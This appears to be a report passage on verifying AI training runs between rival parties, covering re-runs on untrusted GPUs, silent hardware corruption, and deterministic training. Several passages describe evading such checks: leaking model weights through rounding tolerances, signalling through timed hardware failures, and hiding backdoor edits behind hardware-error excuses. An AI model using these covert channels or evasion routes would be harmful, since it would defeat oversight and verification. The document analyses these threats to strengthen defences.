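| Recorded rounding | Up to about 15 times as long in FP64, plus a huge log | Sample at the same high precision | A GPU whose results stay close to the trainer's | The rounding log | A choice of direction for numbers near a rounding boundary |
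| Tolerance | Almost none | Sample at normal speed, plus calibration | Any GPU included in the calibration | The type of GPU and the number formats | Changes smaller than the tolerance |

None of these methods reveals anything about unchecked segments or about harmful examples in the declared data. Allowing a tolerance burdens the trainer least but leaves the most room for tampering. Among the exact methods, only re-running on the same chip places little burden on either side and is fast enough to check whole segments.

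### Can the verifier use the trainer's own type of chip?

A re-run check is usually practical for a client or a commercial auditor, because the re-run can reproduce the same bits at full speed and the verifier can rent the right GPUs.

Rival states may not trust the chips. China might suspect that an American company's GPUs contain a hidden function that helps American trainers pass the check, and inspecting the GPUs would not rule this out. Cankaya cites researchers who sabotaged a chip by changing only the impurities in its silicon. The change leaves the circuit layout intact and is nearly impossible to detect, even with an electron microscope. Researchers in nuclear arms control have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides trust and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

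Cankaya's proposal lets the verifier use the trainer's type of GPU without trusting it. The verifier builds a small, simple computer that holds the trainer's claimed result and sends only the inputs of the calculation to an ordinary GPU. The small computer then compares the GPU's answer with the claimed result. Because the GPU never receives the claimed result, even a rigged GPU cannot copy it and has to do the calculation.

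All three parties' systems would sit in the trainer's data center, cut off from outside networks. No verdict would be sent out until all three agreed. Both sides could monitor every outgoing message through optical splitters, simple glass parts that send the same light signal down two fibers.

Collusion is still possible when the claimed result is withheld, because the trainer supplies the checkpoint and the data and could hide instructions in them for a rigged GPU to detect. The verifier could reduce this risk by emulating a few randomly chosen operations on its own CPUs. This would expose a GPU that falsified much of its work but would probably miss one that falsified a single operation.

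A related design uses a device that hashes all traffic entering or leaving a data center, which commits the trainer to that traffic. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, published by Oxford's AI Governance Initiative. They list the same two options for checking the traffic later: replay on identical but untrusted hardware, and emulation in software.

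They also calculate how much data a tolerance would let a data center's operator smuggle out. If a verifier accepts small rounding differences in a language model's output, the operator can choose between nearly equal words to hide about 0.1 bits in each token. A cluster of 200,000 GPUs, each generating 2,000 tokens per second, could leak 40 million bits per second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. This is a worst case in which the whole cluster generates text and the operator controls all of it, but the risk gives rival states another reason to require a bit-for-bit match.

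Nobody has yet built either system in full. Using the same chip also gets harder over time, because a verifier re-running training years later has to keep that generation of GPU working.

### When the hardware makes a mistake

An honest run can fail an exact check even if both sides use identical chips and complete records, because chips sometimes return wrong results without any error signal. This is called silent data corruption. Meta (2025) reports about one such fault per thousand devices, far more than cosmic rays cause. *Silent Data Corruption by 10x Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (2025) similarly estimates about 1,000 faulty chips per million, using data from Google's computers.

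The most useful recent rate of incidents from faulty GPUs in training comes from ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. In *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026) monitored ByteDance's training jobs for 35 million GPU-hours and found 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs, or one per 1.9 million GPU-hours. Only three incidents caused a visible failure.

At that rate, the run of 69 million GPU-hours would have about 36 incidents, about 30 of them invisible. If nobody noticed those 30 and each spoiled one of the 10,000 segments, a 1% sample would include at least one spoiled segment, and an honest trainer would fail the check, 26% of the time. The true rate could be higher, since the monitoring may have missed some errors, or lower in a cluster whose faulty GPUs have already been removed. ByteDance found only five incidents in the second half of its monitoring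 period.

The size of a mismatch is a poor guide to its cause. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained the same models on 15 faulty machines and on healthy ones. Their compiler fixed the order of all operations, so any difference had to come from faulty hardware. In the worst case, the errors changed the gradient by 5.1%. During pretraining, the loss looked the same as on healthy machines, but the weights drifted away from those on healthy machines. The drift rate was similar on most faulty machines, although some made far more errors than others. A hardware error can therefore start the same kind of drift as a rounding difference. In one fine-tuning run, the loss jumped near the end and the finished model got every test question wrong.

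A single flipped bit can look like rounding or like sabotage, depending on its position. In a BF16 number, flipping the last mantissa bit changes the value by less than 1%, while flipping an exponent bit from 0 to 1 multiplies the value by 2, 4, 16, 256 or more.

In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) deliberately flipped bits while training two small language models. Errors in attention's values and in the feed-forward block caused large jumps in the loss that soon faded. Errors in attention's queries and keys had little effect on the loss at first but changed the final loss most. A verifier who accepts small differences could therefore miss a hardware error with lasting effects.

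### Telling a fault from a forgery

Repeating the calculation on different machines can exclude many explanations for a mismatch. An agreed procedure could go like this:

1. The verifier repeats its re-run on another machine. If its own two results differ, its hardware or kernels are at fault, and a third run will usually show which result was wrong.
2. If the verifier's results agree, the trainer repeats the segment on other GPUs with the original software. If the trainer gets the claimed result again, the two sides are probably using different software or settings, or one side's software has a bug.
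3. If the trainer's new result matches the verifier's, the original record is wrong. The two sides then search for the first operation that went wrong.
4. The trainer identifies the GPU that ran this operation, and both sides run the operation on it many times with the same inputs.

The last step can clear an honest trainer, because faulty GPUs tend to repeat their errors. All the incidents that Lei and colleagues found recurred on the same GPUs, after anything from seconds to days. On one GPU, the wrong numbers appeared in groups of four at regular intervals. The researchers traced them to the matrix unit in one of the chip's execution units. Ordinary arithmetic in that execution unit was correct.

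Standard hardware tests are much less reliable. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that such tests missed more than 60% of the faulty GPUs at ByteDance, because many faults appear only with particular operations and input values. Replaying the exact training work is better but can also fail. Some GPUs made the error in every replay, while others made it about once in 100 million. In a test by Lei and colleagues, a faulty GPU ran the same small training job 50 times and went wrong once. Another faulty GPU passed every test after a reboot, then failed again a month later. An honest trainer may therefore be unable to show that a fault occurred.

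A dishonest trainer could keep a faulty GPU to blame for wrong numbers. To prevent this, the trainer should commit in advance to a record of which GPU did which part of the work. The verifier should also check that the GPU's fault can produce the specific wrong numbers in the record.

Software bugs usually recur on every machine with the same software, but there are exceptions. In one case at ByteDance, the training software read invalid data and wrote outside its assigned memory, which set off the same alarm as a hardware fault.

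Engineers also make the opposite mistake and spend weeks looking for a software bug when the cause is a faulty GPU. Zheng and colleagues describe ten runs from the same checkpoint. The loss jumped in six of them, at different steps, and was normal in the other four. A software bug would normally have made the loss jump at the same step in every run.

### Why doubt about the cause weakens deterrence

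A trainer who can blame a malfunction has less to fear from a failed check. If the verifier detects a forgery 95% of the time but can prove intent in only half of those cases, a forger has a 47.5% chance of being proven to have cheated on purpose. Cankaya warns that false accusations would soon destroy an agreement that treated every technical error as a violation. He proposes that the parties test the system to learn what usually causes false alarms, then agree on steps of increasing disclosure that end in a finding of error or malice. He doesn't specify those steps, partly because that is a political question.

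The verifier could allow a few unexplained mismatches. Suppose it checks 100 segments and tolerates up to two mismatches. An honest trainer whose record contains 30 hardware errors would exceed this limit in about 0.3% of runs, and a trainer who fabricated 10% of the segments would stay within it about 0.2% of the time. But the verifier would have a 95% chance of catching a trainer only if at least about 6% of the segments were fabricated, compared with 3% with no tolerance. A trainer who tampered with only one or two segments would never exceed the limit.

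The hardware excuse therefore protects small, well-placed changes such as backdoors much more than it protects large-scale fabrication.

Failures can also carry hidden messages. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 200,000 GPUs would have about 96 unexpected hardware failures a day. By choosing when each failure interrupts an answer, an operator could send about 1,000 bits a day. The verifier's equipment could similarly leak secrets through deliberate failures, so in their draft, Cankaya and colleagues call for an agreed limit on such failures.

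It is better to catch errors during training, before they enter the record, than to excuse them. The trainer can then return to an earlier checkpoint and repeat the affected steps. Lei and colleagues' monitoring slowed ByteDance's training by 0.86%, which would add 0.6 million GPU-hours to the example run, nearly as much as re-running the 1% sample. Xia and colleagues' method, which repeats the calculation of queries and keys and checks other numbers for unusual jumps, added 1.65–6.76% to the running time of two small models. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) tests a method that detects suspicious weight updates and repeats the latest step when it finds one. This limited the damage in models with up to 1.3 billion parameters, but some corruption behaved like harmless rounding noise.

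### Why trainers want determinism anyway

Developers have their own reasons to make training repeatable, which affects who pays for what. If a developer already uses deterministic kernels to find faults, the resulting slowdown is not a cost of verification. The costs that verification adds are the sample, the storage, the records and the secure facility.

ByteDance trains deterministically in production. Zheng and colleagues report that this cut debugging time by 70% and changed the time per step by less than 0.01%, which would be under 7,000 GPU-hours in the example run. When a run behaves strangely, engineers give two halves of the cluster the same data and compare hashes of the results. Any difference identifies the group of machines with the fault, and training can resume within an hour. By mid-2026 the system had found 40 faulty GPUs.

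The reported slowdown is far below the few percent expected from tests of common deterministic kernels. ByteDance's engineers rewrote kernels whose results depended on thread timing, so someone training with standard libraries may lose more speed. They also made the GPUs combine gradients in a fixed order, because a broken network card could otherwise make NVIDIA's communication library switch routes and add the gradients in a different order.

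Google also uses repeatable steps to find faulty hardware. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that the training software immediately repeated any step with suspicious measurements and compared checksums from each chip. It repeated about 0.25% of steps, and 6% of those repeats revealed real hardware errors. Finding a faulty machine took a few minutes, whereas in earlier large runs it could take many hours.

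Reinforcement learning is another reason to want bitwise-identical results, since it can be more stable when the generating and training programs produce the same bits. DeepSeek's developers also wanted this match.

ByteDance, DeepSeek and Google therefore already have much of what a verifier with the same chips would need, and Zheng and colleagues expect deterministic training to become standard for large models. But these companies built their systems for their own clusters. Google continues training on fewer chips when some fail, so a verifier would need a record of every such change. ByteDance's engineers found that moving a job from 64 to 128 GPUs without preserving the original calculation changed the loss more than a faulty GPU did. A verifier with a smaller cluster could therefore mistake the effect of its own setup for a fault in the trainer's record.
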